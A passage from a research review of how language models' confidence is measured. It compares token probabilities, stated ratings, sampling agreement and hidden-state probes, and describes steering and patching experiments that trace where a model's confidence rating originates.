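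Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess. Along the path from the bare question to the original prompt, adding the request for a probability changed the AUROC by only 0.002. The short-guess instruction probably matters because a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so a one-word answer gets a low probability even if the model is confident in it. How low varies by question, which makes the probabilities worse at ranking answers. Another of Kim and Kang's experiments fits this explanation. When the questions came with lettered options, so that the answer was a single letter under every prompt, changing the prompt shifted the AUROC gap between the two signals by only 0.043 on average and never changed which signal was better.

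The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, including Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters. It was weaker and had no consistent direction in versions of the five main models without chat training.

No prompt gives a neutral measurement of token confidence. Kim and Kang recommend computing it under the prompt that produced the answer, where it ranked answers best. But the model built that answer from the tokens it assigned the highest probability at each step, which helps raise the score under the same prompt. Under the original prompt, these answers scored 0.187 higher than the answers the same models had given to the short-guess prompt. When scored after the bare question, the two sets of answers got almost the same scores.

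Token confidence is therefore not a fixed standard for judging stated confidence. A weak correlation between the two, like the one reported across 30 models in the first section, could mean that the stated ratings don't reflect the model's internal estimate, or that the token probabilities partly depend on how the answer is phrased.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) found a similar dependence on the prompt in 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, which answered multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The probabilities of the option letters had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.11 when the prompt asked only for an answer, and 0.28 when it gave five examples and also asked for confidence in words. With the simpler prompt, letter probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among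 sampled answers and then stated percentages. When a subset of the models answered without options, token probabilities had an ECE of 0.537, worse than the 0.490 for confidence phrases converted into numbers.

### Rating a supplied answer

Kim and Kang also tested what affects stated confidence. They filled in the answer after "Guess:" themselves, so the model wrote only the probability. The answer was either the correct one from the dataset or a wrong one that another model had given to the same question.

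On average, the correct answer got a rating only 0.056 higher than the incorrect one. Its rating was higher in 32% of the pairs, the same in 46% and lower in 22%. Counting each tie as half, the correct answer had the higher rating in 55% of the pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The AUROC of 0.702 for the models' own answers mostly reflects comparisons between answers to different questions, while this test compares two answers to the same question. A rating that depends mainly on how easy the question looks would do reasonably well on the first comparison and badly on the second, so the two results need not conflict. The ratings did respond to absurd answers, averaging only 0.183 when the supplied answer came from an unrelated question.

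The test is also hard because it includes only questions that at least one other model got wrong. The models answered 24% of these correctly, compared with 77% of the remaining questions. A model that doesn't know an answer may have no internal information that would help it recognise the right one. The weak separation therefore shows that the ratings carry little information about such answers, but not that the models had information they failed to report.

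Ratings also depend on how an answer is worded, which is harder to justify. On TriviaQA, which lists several acceptable forms of each answer, the standard form got a rating 0.114 higher than the first listed alternative, although both are correct. When Kim and Kang supplied the alternative form of the right answer, the models rated the wrong answer slightly higher. The standard form is closer to the models' own wording, matching their correct answers in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alternative. Stated confidence may therefore depend partly on how familiar an answer looks, a weakness it would share with token confidence.

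The models also rated their own wrong answers 0.044 higher than other models' wrong answers to the same questions. The prompt did not identify which model had written each answer, so this may simply mean that a model finds its own answer more plausible.

### A pre-registered comparison of three scores

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) fixed their hypotheses and success criteria before running their main experiments. They tested five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six sets of 500 questions, three on factual recall and three on mathematics.

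They first checked whether stated confidence was consistent across three formats. One requested a whole number from 0 to 100, and another offered five labels from "certain" to "no idea". In the third, the model could answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and none for passing. They required rank correlations of at least 0.60 between the formats:

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
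|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

Part of the explanation is that the ratings hardly varied. Of 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, which limits how strongly they could correlate with anything else. The formats also contradicted each other. Under the scoring rule, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. A model that was really 90% sure would gain 0.7 points on average by answering, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had given a rating of 90 or more.

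Ghosh and colleagues then compared three scores: the stated labels converted into numbers, the agreement among ten sampled answers, and a probe trained to predict from the model's activations whether its samples would disagree. They calibrated each score separately for each model and set of questions. On the 842 test questions for which all three were available, the models answered 28% correctly. The last row of the table, calculated from that accuracy, shows what a constant rating of 28% would get:

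| Score | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
| Always 28% | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |

Stated confidence had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the three measures, but its resolution (how far accuracy differs between high and low ratings) was only half that of sampling agreement. Ghosh and colleagues compare it to a weather forecaster who always predicts the historical average chance of rain, and who is therefore well calibrated but no help in deciding when to take an umbrella. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, calibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.50.

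Even the resolution of 0.032 may be too high, because the scores were calibrated separately on each question set and then pooled. Suppose a model gives every question the same label, and gets 15% right on one set and 45% on another of equal size. Calibration turns the label into 0.15 on the first set and 0.45 on the second. The pooled scores then have a resolution of 0.0225, even though the model gave every question the same label. Raw stated confidence and the probe's score correlated at only 0.086, but at 0.83 after calibration. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the increase mostly to differences in difficulty between the sets, which suggests that the effect of pooling was large. Pooling raises the resolution of all three scores, so the true advantage of sampling agreement over stated confidence is probably more than twofold.

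The comparison also covers only 10 of the 30 combinations of model and question set. The protocol excluded stated confidence wherever a model used fewer than three distinct values, which removed some of the cases where stated confidence was least informative.

Two of the five hypotheses failed outright. One was that the three formats would agree. The other was that sampling agreement would have the lowest ECE, followed by the probe and then stated confidence. In the planned analysis, the ECEs of these three measures differed by less than 0.01, and the interval for the difference included zero.

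A third hypothesis was that features of the question, such as its length or whether it included a date, would explain where stated confidence differed from the other scores. The pattern was not consistent across models and question sets. Ghosh and colleagues could not test the fourth hypothesis, about the effect of chat training, because the 7-billion-parameter model without chat training used almost only the labels "certain" and "no idea".

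The results partly supported the last hypothesis, about the layers of the network. A probe could predict disagreement among sampled answers at an earlier layer for factual questions than for mathematics, on average 7% of the way through the network compared with 28%. The researchers designed the finer analysis that produced these figures after seeing a marginal result. The hypothesis also predicted that the signal would appear earlier in larger models, but it did not. In 9 of the 11 factual comparisons, a simple classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at that early layer.

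### Combining the scores in reasoning models

Sampling agreement does not always beat stated confidence. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 tasks. When they used several answers to a question, they averaged the ratings of those that gave the most common answer. The average AUROCs were:

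| Score | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight answers | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, two answers | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, eight answers | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of both scores, two answers | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

These models reason at length before they rate an answer, which makes ratings more informative (see the previous section). Agreement between two answers is also at a disadvantage because its score has only two possible values, match or no match.

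Combining the scores with two answers worked better than using either score alone with eight. Del and colleagues conclude that the scores carry complementary information. That may be right, but averaging two noisy measurements of a single internal estimate would also help, because their errors partly cancel. The rank correlation between the scores rose as the researchers added samples, so some of the disagreement with few samples was probably noise. A low correlation between stated confidence and a score based on a few samples is therefore weak evidence that they have different sources.

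### Errors that a model repeats

A model may give the same wrong answer every time, so agreement among its answers doesn't guarantee that they are correct, however many are sampled. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and state that it does not address errors a model makes consistently. On TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy.

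Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model repeated, in meaning, in all 15 samples. On test sets where every wrong answer was of this kind, the AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors. This collapse follows almost directly from the definition, since the researchers selected the errors for their lack of disagreement. The results for scores that played no part in the selection tell us more:

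| Score | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |

Both scores performed worse on the repeated errors, though P(True) declined less. In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models on science questions, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors as the smaller ones. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

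Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that models often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly on GPQA, a set of very difficult four-option science questions. In 77% of the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, at least 80% of the 50 sampled answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often (62%) and was wrong less often when it did (36%), although the two models were about equally accurate overall. Some GPQA questions may have faulty answer keys, which would inflate these error rates.

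Part of the agreement among samples reflected an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions. The main experiment could not reveal this because all its samples used one order.

Newer models also tend to repeat their answers, including wrong ones. In a smaller test by Ding, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the GPQA questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same answer in all five samples on 92% to 97% of the questions in a law school admission test. The models got very few questions wrong, but they repeated those errors in every sample.

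Asking a different model helps only if it makes different errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 GPQA questions they both got wrong, about twice the rate Ding expected by chance. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap on questions without answer options. Only 9.6% of one Qwen model's repeated errors were also repeated errors for Llama 3.1 70B.

Repeated errors also make it hard to tell whether stated confidence reflects an internal estimate. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer ten times and states 95% confidence each time. The rating is far too high as an estimate of whether the answer is correct, but it may accurately reflect the model's strong preference for that answer. The ten replies can't confirm this, because a model that writes "95%" after every answer out of habit would produce the same ones.

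## What hidden states show about the model's knowledge

Even when a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its activations may contain some sign that the answer is doubtful. Researchers usually look for such signs with a probe.

### How a probe works

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, *h*, at every token. To build a correctness probe, researchers let the model answer many questions, save *h* from one layer and one token position for each question, and mark the answers as right or wrong. A linear probe, as *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) defines it, has one weight for each number in *h*, plus a constant *b*:

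predicted chance of a right answer = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to fit the marks and leaves the language model unchanged. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the prediction depends on how far *h* lies along it. A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training data by chance, so researchers test it on questions held back from training.

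A probe's results need to be compared with those of simpler predictors. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last token of a programming task predicted whether the model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657.

Even a probe that beats such baselines shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) tested whether a model uses the information read by a probe that predicts problem difficulty. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed the probe's prediction but not the length of the model's reasoning at the strength tested.

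### Miao and Ungar's two directions

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that poor stated confidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, each with and without chat training, on TriviaQA, MMLU, TruthfulQA and MATH.

One prompt told the model to solve the problem and did not mention confidence. Another told it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 without solving the problem. A joint prompt asked for a rating and then a solution.

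The model answered each question 50 times, and an accuracy probe learned to predict the share of right answers, much as in the training of P(IK). A separate probe learned to predict the stated rating under the rating-only prompt. Both probes used activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

In Qwen2.5 7B without chat training, the accuracy probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the model's accuracy over repeated samples. On test questions, probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in ratings.

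Miao and Ungar then measured the cosine similarity between the two probes' weights, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They infer that the model probably represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states. They report that this separation holds across models and datasets, but their detailed figures for the correlation and the cosines come from this one Qwen model.

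### Whether perpendicular weights mean separate signals

Activations in models of this size have roughly 4,000 dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in such a space typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so values below 0.04 are close to what unrelated directions would give. The probes therefore use different weights, but their outputs could still be similar.

Suppose two of the numbers in *h* each equal the model's internal estimate plus independent noise. One probe uses only the first number, and another uses only the second. Their weights are perpendicular, but if each number's noise has a quarter of the estimate's variance, the probes' outputs correlate at 0.8.

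Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters that judged whether conclusions followed from premises. They compared the direction between the average activations for valid and invalid conclusions with the direction that determines whether the model answers YES or NO. The cosine between the two directions was only about 0.26, yet the YES-or-NO direction separated valid from invalid conclusions as well as the best probe did.

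Miao and Ungar anticipated this objection and extracted ten directions for each signal. When they removed all ten accuracy directions, the rating probe kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance. When they removed all ten rating directions, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. Neither set of directions explained more than 5.6% of the variance in the other signal. These results support the claim that the two signals are mostly independent much better than the cosine does.

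But we would also expect independent signals if the ratings barely tracked accuracy. A probe that predicts the ratings well reproduces whatever they depend on, so its predictions would barely track accuracy either. The geometry would then describe the poor ratings in terms of activations without explaining where they come from.

### Rating and solving in one prompt

For the joint prompt, Miao and Ungar defined the directions differently, subtracting the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings and doing the same for accuracy. The cosine between these two directions reached +0.26 at layer 21 under the rating-only prompt, but fell to −0.63 at layer 15 under the joint prompt. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and conclude that solving a problem disrupts the model's assessment of its confidence.

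The joint prompt requests the rating before the solution, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before any reasoning has taken place. The measurement can therefore show at most an effect of the instruction to solve the problem, not an effect of reasoning.

The two prompts also end differently. The rating-only prompt ends with "Confidence:", so the next token should be the rating, while the joint prompt ends with instructions on how to format the answer. Activations partly reflect what the model is about to write, so the change from +0.26 to −0.63 could come from the prompts' layout. The same problem affects the comparison of probe weights, which came from the answer-only and rating-only prompts. To isolate the effect of solving, researchers could have the model write its solution in one condition but not the other, and measure activations just before the rating in both. They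 could also check whether the model, under the joint prompt, gives higher ratings to questions it gets wrong, as opposing directions would suggest.

### Steering the rating towards the probe's estimate

Miao and Ungar also tested whether the direction for stated confidence affects what the model writes. They added notes to the rating-only prompt, ranging from a warning that the model should be "extremely uncertain" to encouragement to trust its reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for ratings below 25 from the average for ratings above 75, then averaged these differences over questions. They then used activation steering, adding the resulting vector to the model's activations as it wrote its rating.

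On MATH, the average rating moved with the strength and sign of the vector:

| Model | Strength −0.75 | No steering | Strength +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2 | 45.3 | 85.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.3 | 66.0 | 92.5 |

A vector made from MATH questions also shifted ratings on the other datasets, though unevenly. Between the same two vector strengths, Llama's average rating on MMLU rose from 3.6 to 76.2, but Qwen's rose only from 58.3 to 68.8. Vectors from the models without chat training also shifted the ratings of the chat versions. The direction influences the rating, but it may represent an instruction to be cautious or bold, because the high and low ratings used to make the vector came from prompts with different notes.

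Their correction has two stages. The accuracy probe first estimates the model's chance of answering the question correctly. The researchers then look up the steering strength that produces that rating on average, and apply it. If the probe estimates 40%, they choose the strength at which the model's average rating is 40. For comparison, they tested SteerConf, which combines ratings from cautious and confident prompts. The calibration errors (ECE) on MATH were:

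| Model | Ordinary rating | SteerConf | Two-stage correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

Miao and Ungar describe the improvement as four- to sevenfold, but these figures give factors of about 4, 11 and 3.

The correction makes the model output the probe's estimate. A user could get much the same benefit by displaying that estimate next to the answer, but Miao and Ungar do not report how well the probe performs alone. Steering would work just as well with an estimate from outside the model, such as one from a classifier that sees only the question. The lower error therefore shows that the probe's estimates are good and that steering can change the rating, but not that the model had its own estimate and failed to report it.

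### A clearer case of readout failure

Villuri and colleagues asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions was valid. Half were invalid, but the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even on forms of argument absent from the probe's training data.

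Most of this information was already in the model's output probabilities. YES was always more probable than NO, but usually by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. That margin alone had an AUROC of 0.89, and choosing a new cut-off for it raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to about the same level, mainly by moving the margins towards the original cut-off while largely preserving their order. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.01 higher than the margin's.

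Here the readout did fail, and a prompt could repair it. A more complicated failure occurred when the answers were arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO. One arrangement gave the 4-billion-parameter model an AUROC of 0.03. The model had the information but attached it to the wrong letters, and changing the cut-off could not correct that.

The experiment tested logical judgements, not ratings, but it suggests a way to test Miao and Ungar's claim. An average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, like the one Merdjanovska and colleagues computed, might track accuracy better than the rating the model writes. If so, part of the problem would be how the model turns those probabilities into one number. If the accuracy probe still did much better than the average, more of the information the probe uses would be missing from the model's output.

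### Easy questions and familiar topics

An accuracy probe might only detect whether a question is easy or about a familiar topic. It would still be useful for predicting errors, even if the model did not assess its own knowledge.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how much a question alone reveals. They used a small sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which turns a question into numbers that describe its meaning but can store few facts. A classifier on those numbers predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. They compared it with a probe on Llama's own activations, using two sets of factual questions, and then made the test harder by using subject areas that were absent from the training data:

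| Questions | AUROC, small encoder | AUROC, Llama's activations |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel, new subject areas | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mintaka, new subject areas and no two-option questions | 0.62 | 0.73 |

On the original ParaRel questions, the encoder achieved most of the probe's success without any access to Llama. The probe's advantage over the encoder was larger on new subject areas, so Llama's activations did contain some additional information. But much simpler scores did better than the probe there. These scores used only Llama's highest probabilities for the first answer token, and had AUROCs of 0.73 on ParaRel and 0.76 on Mintaka when the prompt told Llama to answer in one word.

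Villuri and colleagues found similar shortcuts when models wrote their own conclusions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for a probe. Before the model had written an answer, four features of the question predicted correctness better than every probe on unfamiliar forms of argument. A probe's success may therefore reflect the text more than the model's knowledge, as with the word-based classifier in Ghosh and colleagues' study.

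Simple baselines matter in practical uses too. In *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict from a model's activations whether the model could answer a question. On Natural Questions, the predictions for Llama 3 8B were right 73.8% of the time when made before the model answered and up to 75.4% when made afterwards. But Llama answered 27.5% of these questions correctly, so always predicting failure would have been right 72.5% of the time. On MMLU, the predictions made before answering were right 72.0% of the time, well above the 62.5% from always predicting success.

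Ni and colleagues also tried to catch overconfident predictions. They had the model list possible answers and used these to make multiple-choice versions of the question. If the network predicted that the model could answer the original question but none of these versions, they changed the prediction to "doesn't know". On Natural Questions, this raised the share of Llama's wrong answers that they caught from 86.7% to 91.5%. The share could only rise, because the method never changes a prediction in the other direction. Their figures imply that 57% of the changed cases were wrong answers, compared with 45% of all the cases where the network had first predicted that the model could answer, so the method picked out wrong answers only somewhat better than chance.

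In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), features of the question predicted correctness across different questions about as well as hidden states did. But hidden states still helped distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question, which the question's difficulty can't explain.

### Recall without truth

A probe could also detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, regardless of whether the resulting answer is true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago. The model may use that same association to say correctly that he taught law there or wrongly that he was born there.

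In one study, researchers gave 12,293 incomplete factual statements to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. To find out how an error arose, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for right answers. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 other errors.

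They then tested how well various scores separated right answers from each kind of error:

| Source of the score | Llama, associated errors | Llama, other errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe, subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe, attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
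| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page detected the other errors almost as well as the probes did, without using the model's activations. This supports the claim that the probes largely detect whether the model knows about the subject. But the last-token probe's AUROC on Llama's associated errors was 0.69, well above chance, so the hidden states also seem to contain some information about correctness.

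The result is also partly due to how Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors. They selected errors that depend on the subject as strongly as right answers do, so it is unsurprising that attention to the subject can't separate the two. They acknowledge this, and point out that altering the activations at the subject's name and at the last token also affected right answers and associated errors in similar ways.

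Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall but about 29% for the most popular subjects, which people are more likely to ask about. Training Llama to refuse questions that led to associated errors generalized poorly, and it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind. After training on questions that led to its other errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

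Cheang and colleagues did not test stated confidence. If confidence ratings draw on the same signs of recall, a model would state high confidence in its associated errors even with a perfectly faithful readout.

### Whether a model has privileged access to its own correctness

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the privileged access hypothesis, that a model can use internal information about itself which outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains the usual test. Researchers train one model to predict its own behaviour, and train a second model on the same data to predict the first model's behaviour. If the first model has privileged access, its predictions should be more accurate than the second model's.

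Results for behaviour in general are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage when Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B predicted how changes to a prompt would affect their replies. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's own explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models that gave the same answers.

For correctness, *Generalized Correctness Models* provides a direct test. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, either from the question alone or with the answer included. With the question alone, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These figures say little, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would do as well. The AUROCs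 are more informative:

| Model whose success is predicted | Model making the prediction | AUROC, question only | AUROC, with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

Averaging the two self-predictions and the two cross-predictions cancels out any overall advantage one model has. With the question alone, the averages are 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.743 for cross-prediction. For two pairs of smaller models, self-prediction leads by 0.009 and 0.005. These leads are too small to establish privileged access, but they don't rule out a weak form of it. When the answer is included, cross-prediction is better by 0.017, perhaps because a model tends to find its own mistakes plausible.

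Ashuach and colleagues argue that such tests can hide privileged information because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. In their study, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. A second model's activations can therefore predict the first model's success by reflecting the second model's own chance of success. So Ashuach and colleagues turned to questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. There, a model's own activations had a modest advantage on factual questions, of 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on two of the question sets. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew from about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, as we might expect if it came from recalling facts.

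Selecting questions that only one of the two models answers correctly also exaggerates the advantage of using a model's own activations. On these questions, any sign in the other model's activations that it will succeed points to the wrong prediction. The gap still suggests that activations contain information specific to each model, but it mostly disappeared on ordinary sets of questions.

Much of the remaining signal comes from the topic. When Ashuach and colleagues gave the models only the names and nouns from each factual question, probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over chance, although those words alone did not identify the question.

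## Interventions inside the network that trace the rating to its source

To trace where a rating comes from, researchers change the activations at a particular token and layer and check whether the rating changes. Probes alone can't show the source, and neither can the separate directions that Miao and Ungar found for accuracy and stated confidence.

Suppose a prompt contains the question about peaches, the answer "California", a line break and then a request for a rating. The prompt ends with "Confidence:", and the next token the model writes is the rating.

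Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activations at the line break can therefore reflect the question and "California", but not the request for a rating, which comes later.

### Four kinds of intervention

| Method | What researchers do in the example | What a change in the rating suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Add a vector to the activations at the line break that points from low-confidence cases to high-confidence ones | This direction at this token influences the rating |
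| Patching | Spoil the answer "California", then restore the original activations at the line break only | The line break holds enough information to bring back some of the rating |
| Swapping | Replace the activations at the line break with those from another question and answer | The line break carries a level of confidence that transfers between questions |
| Attention blocking | Stop later tokens from reading the line break | The rating depends on information that travels along this path |

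Any intervention might disturb the rating, so researchers usually repeat it at a neighbouring token as a control.

### Confidence stored before the request

Kumaran and colleagues used these methods to compare two accounts of stated confidence. In the first, the model computes its confidence on request, looking back at the question and answer when it reaches the final colon. In the second, the model evaluates the answer right after processing it, stores the result in the activations at the line break, and retrieves that result when asked for its confidence.

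If the model computes its confidence only when asked, the line break may hold facts about peaches and California but should not hold a confidence level, so steering there towards higher or lower confidence should not change the rating. If the model stores its confidence, steering at the line break should change the rating, and should do so in earlier layers than steering at the final colon.

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and questions from TriviaQA. Gemma first answered the questions. It then received each question with its own answer in a new prompt and had to respond with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning.

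The researchers computed the steering vector by subtracting the average activations for 25 answers with the lowest ratings from those for 25 answers with the highest. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector reflects a difference in confidence, not correctness. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the ratings most in layers 21 to 25, while steering at the final colon had its largest effect in layers 30 to 35. Steering also worked at the answer's last token, but not at its first token or at the token just after the line break.

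The patching experiment replaced the network's input at every answer token with an average from other cases, and ratings that had been high fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break in layer 25 brought back 24.3% of the lost confidence, so a rating that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05 would recover to about 0.27. Doing the same at the next token brought back nothing (−1.4%). Restoring the late-layer activations at the final colon brought back nearly all of the lost confidence, as expected, since the model produces the rating from the activations there.

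They also tried the reverse, leaving the answer intact and replacing only the activations at the line break with their average across high- and low-confidence cases. This only partly disrupted the ratings, so the model either has other ways to produce a rating or spreads the information over several layers.

To test whether the line break carries confidence or only the content of the answer, Kumaran and colleagues swapped activations there between questions of similar length. Activations from low-confidence cases lowered the ratings of high-confidence ones, and the reverse swap raised the ratings of low-confidence ones. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between cases with the same level of confidence, and they peaked at layer 26. If the line break held only facts about the answer, activations from a question on another subject would not be expected to shift the rating in a consistent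 direction.

### The path from the answer to the rating

Attention blocking traced how the information travels. With the ten-phrase prompt, the researchers counted how often the first token of the rating changed:

| Path blocked | Ratings changed |
|---|---|
| From the question and answer to the final colon | about 10%, the same as the control |
| From the line break to the final colon | no effect |
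| From the line break to all later tokens | 20% |
| From the last answer token to all later tokens | 50% |
| The same, but the line break can still read that token | 20% |
| From every answer token to all later tokens | 70% |
| The same, but the line break can still read them | 40% |

The final colon does not seem to get information directly from either the answer or the line break. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information travels through the more than one hundred tokens of instructions between the line break and the colon, so they tried a much shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. With this prompt, blocking the path from the line break to the final colon changed up to 21% of the ratings, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the path from the answer to the line break changed about 20%, in layers 22 to 28. This order fits the storage account, in which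 confidence reaches the line break first and the colon later.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that these results rule out computation on request and that storage is the dominant route. But the results rule out such computation only at the final colon. The long prompt includes an instruction to judge "how likely the answer above is to be correct", and the model could attend to "California" and evaluate it at any token of that instruction. When only the line break could read the answer, 40% of the ratings still changed. Much of the information about the answer must therefore reach the rating by other paths, and some of these could involve an evaluation that begins after the request. The experiments are good evidence that storage happens, but weaker evidence that it is the dominant route.

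The line break comes before the request, but the prompt opens by telling the model that it will see "an answer you previously provided". Although that sentence does not mention confidence, it may lead the model to expect some sort of review. Kumaran and colleagues point out that a network's activations depend only on the preceding text, so it makes no difference whether the model wrote the answer or read it. This is true if the preceding text is the same, but here it differed because the prompt that produced the answers began with the instructions about confidence. The experiments therefore show that Gemma evaluates an answer when it reads one, before anyone requests a rating. To show that it does so while answering an ordinary question, researchers would have to intervene just after an answer in a conversation that had not mentioned confidence or earlier answers.

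### What the stored signal contains

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the stored signal simply summarises the answer's token probabilities. They predicted Gemma's ratings from six measures: the average, minimum, maximum and variance of the answer's log-probabilities, and the log-probabilities of its first and last tokens. Together, these measures explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. Activations at the line break explained a further 38% at layer 40, the best layer. In a separate analysis with a tuned probe, those activations explained about 75%, so 38% may be an underestimate.

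Interventions at the token just before the answer support the same conclusion. Steering, patching or replacing the activations there had no effect on the rating, even though those activations determine the probabilities for the answer's first token.

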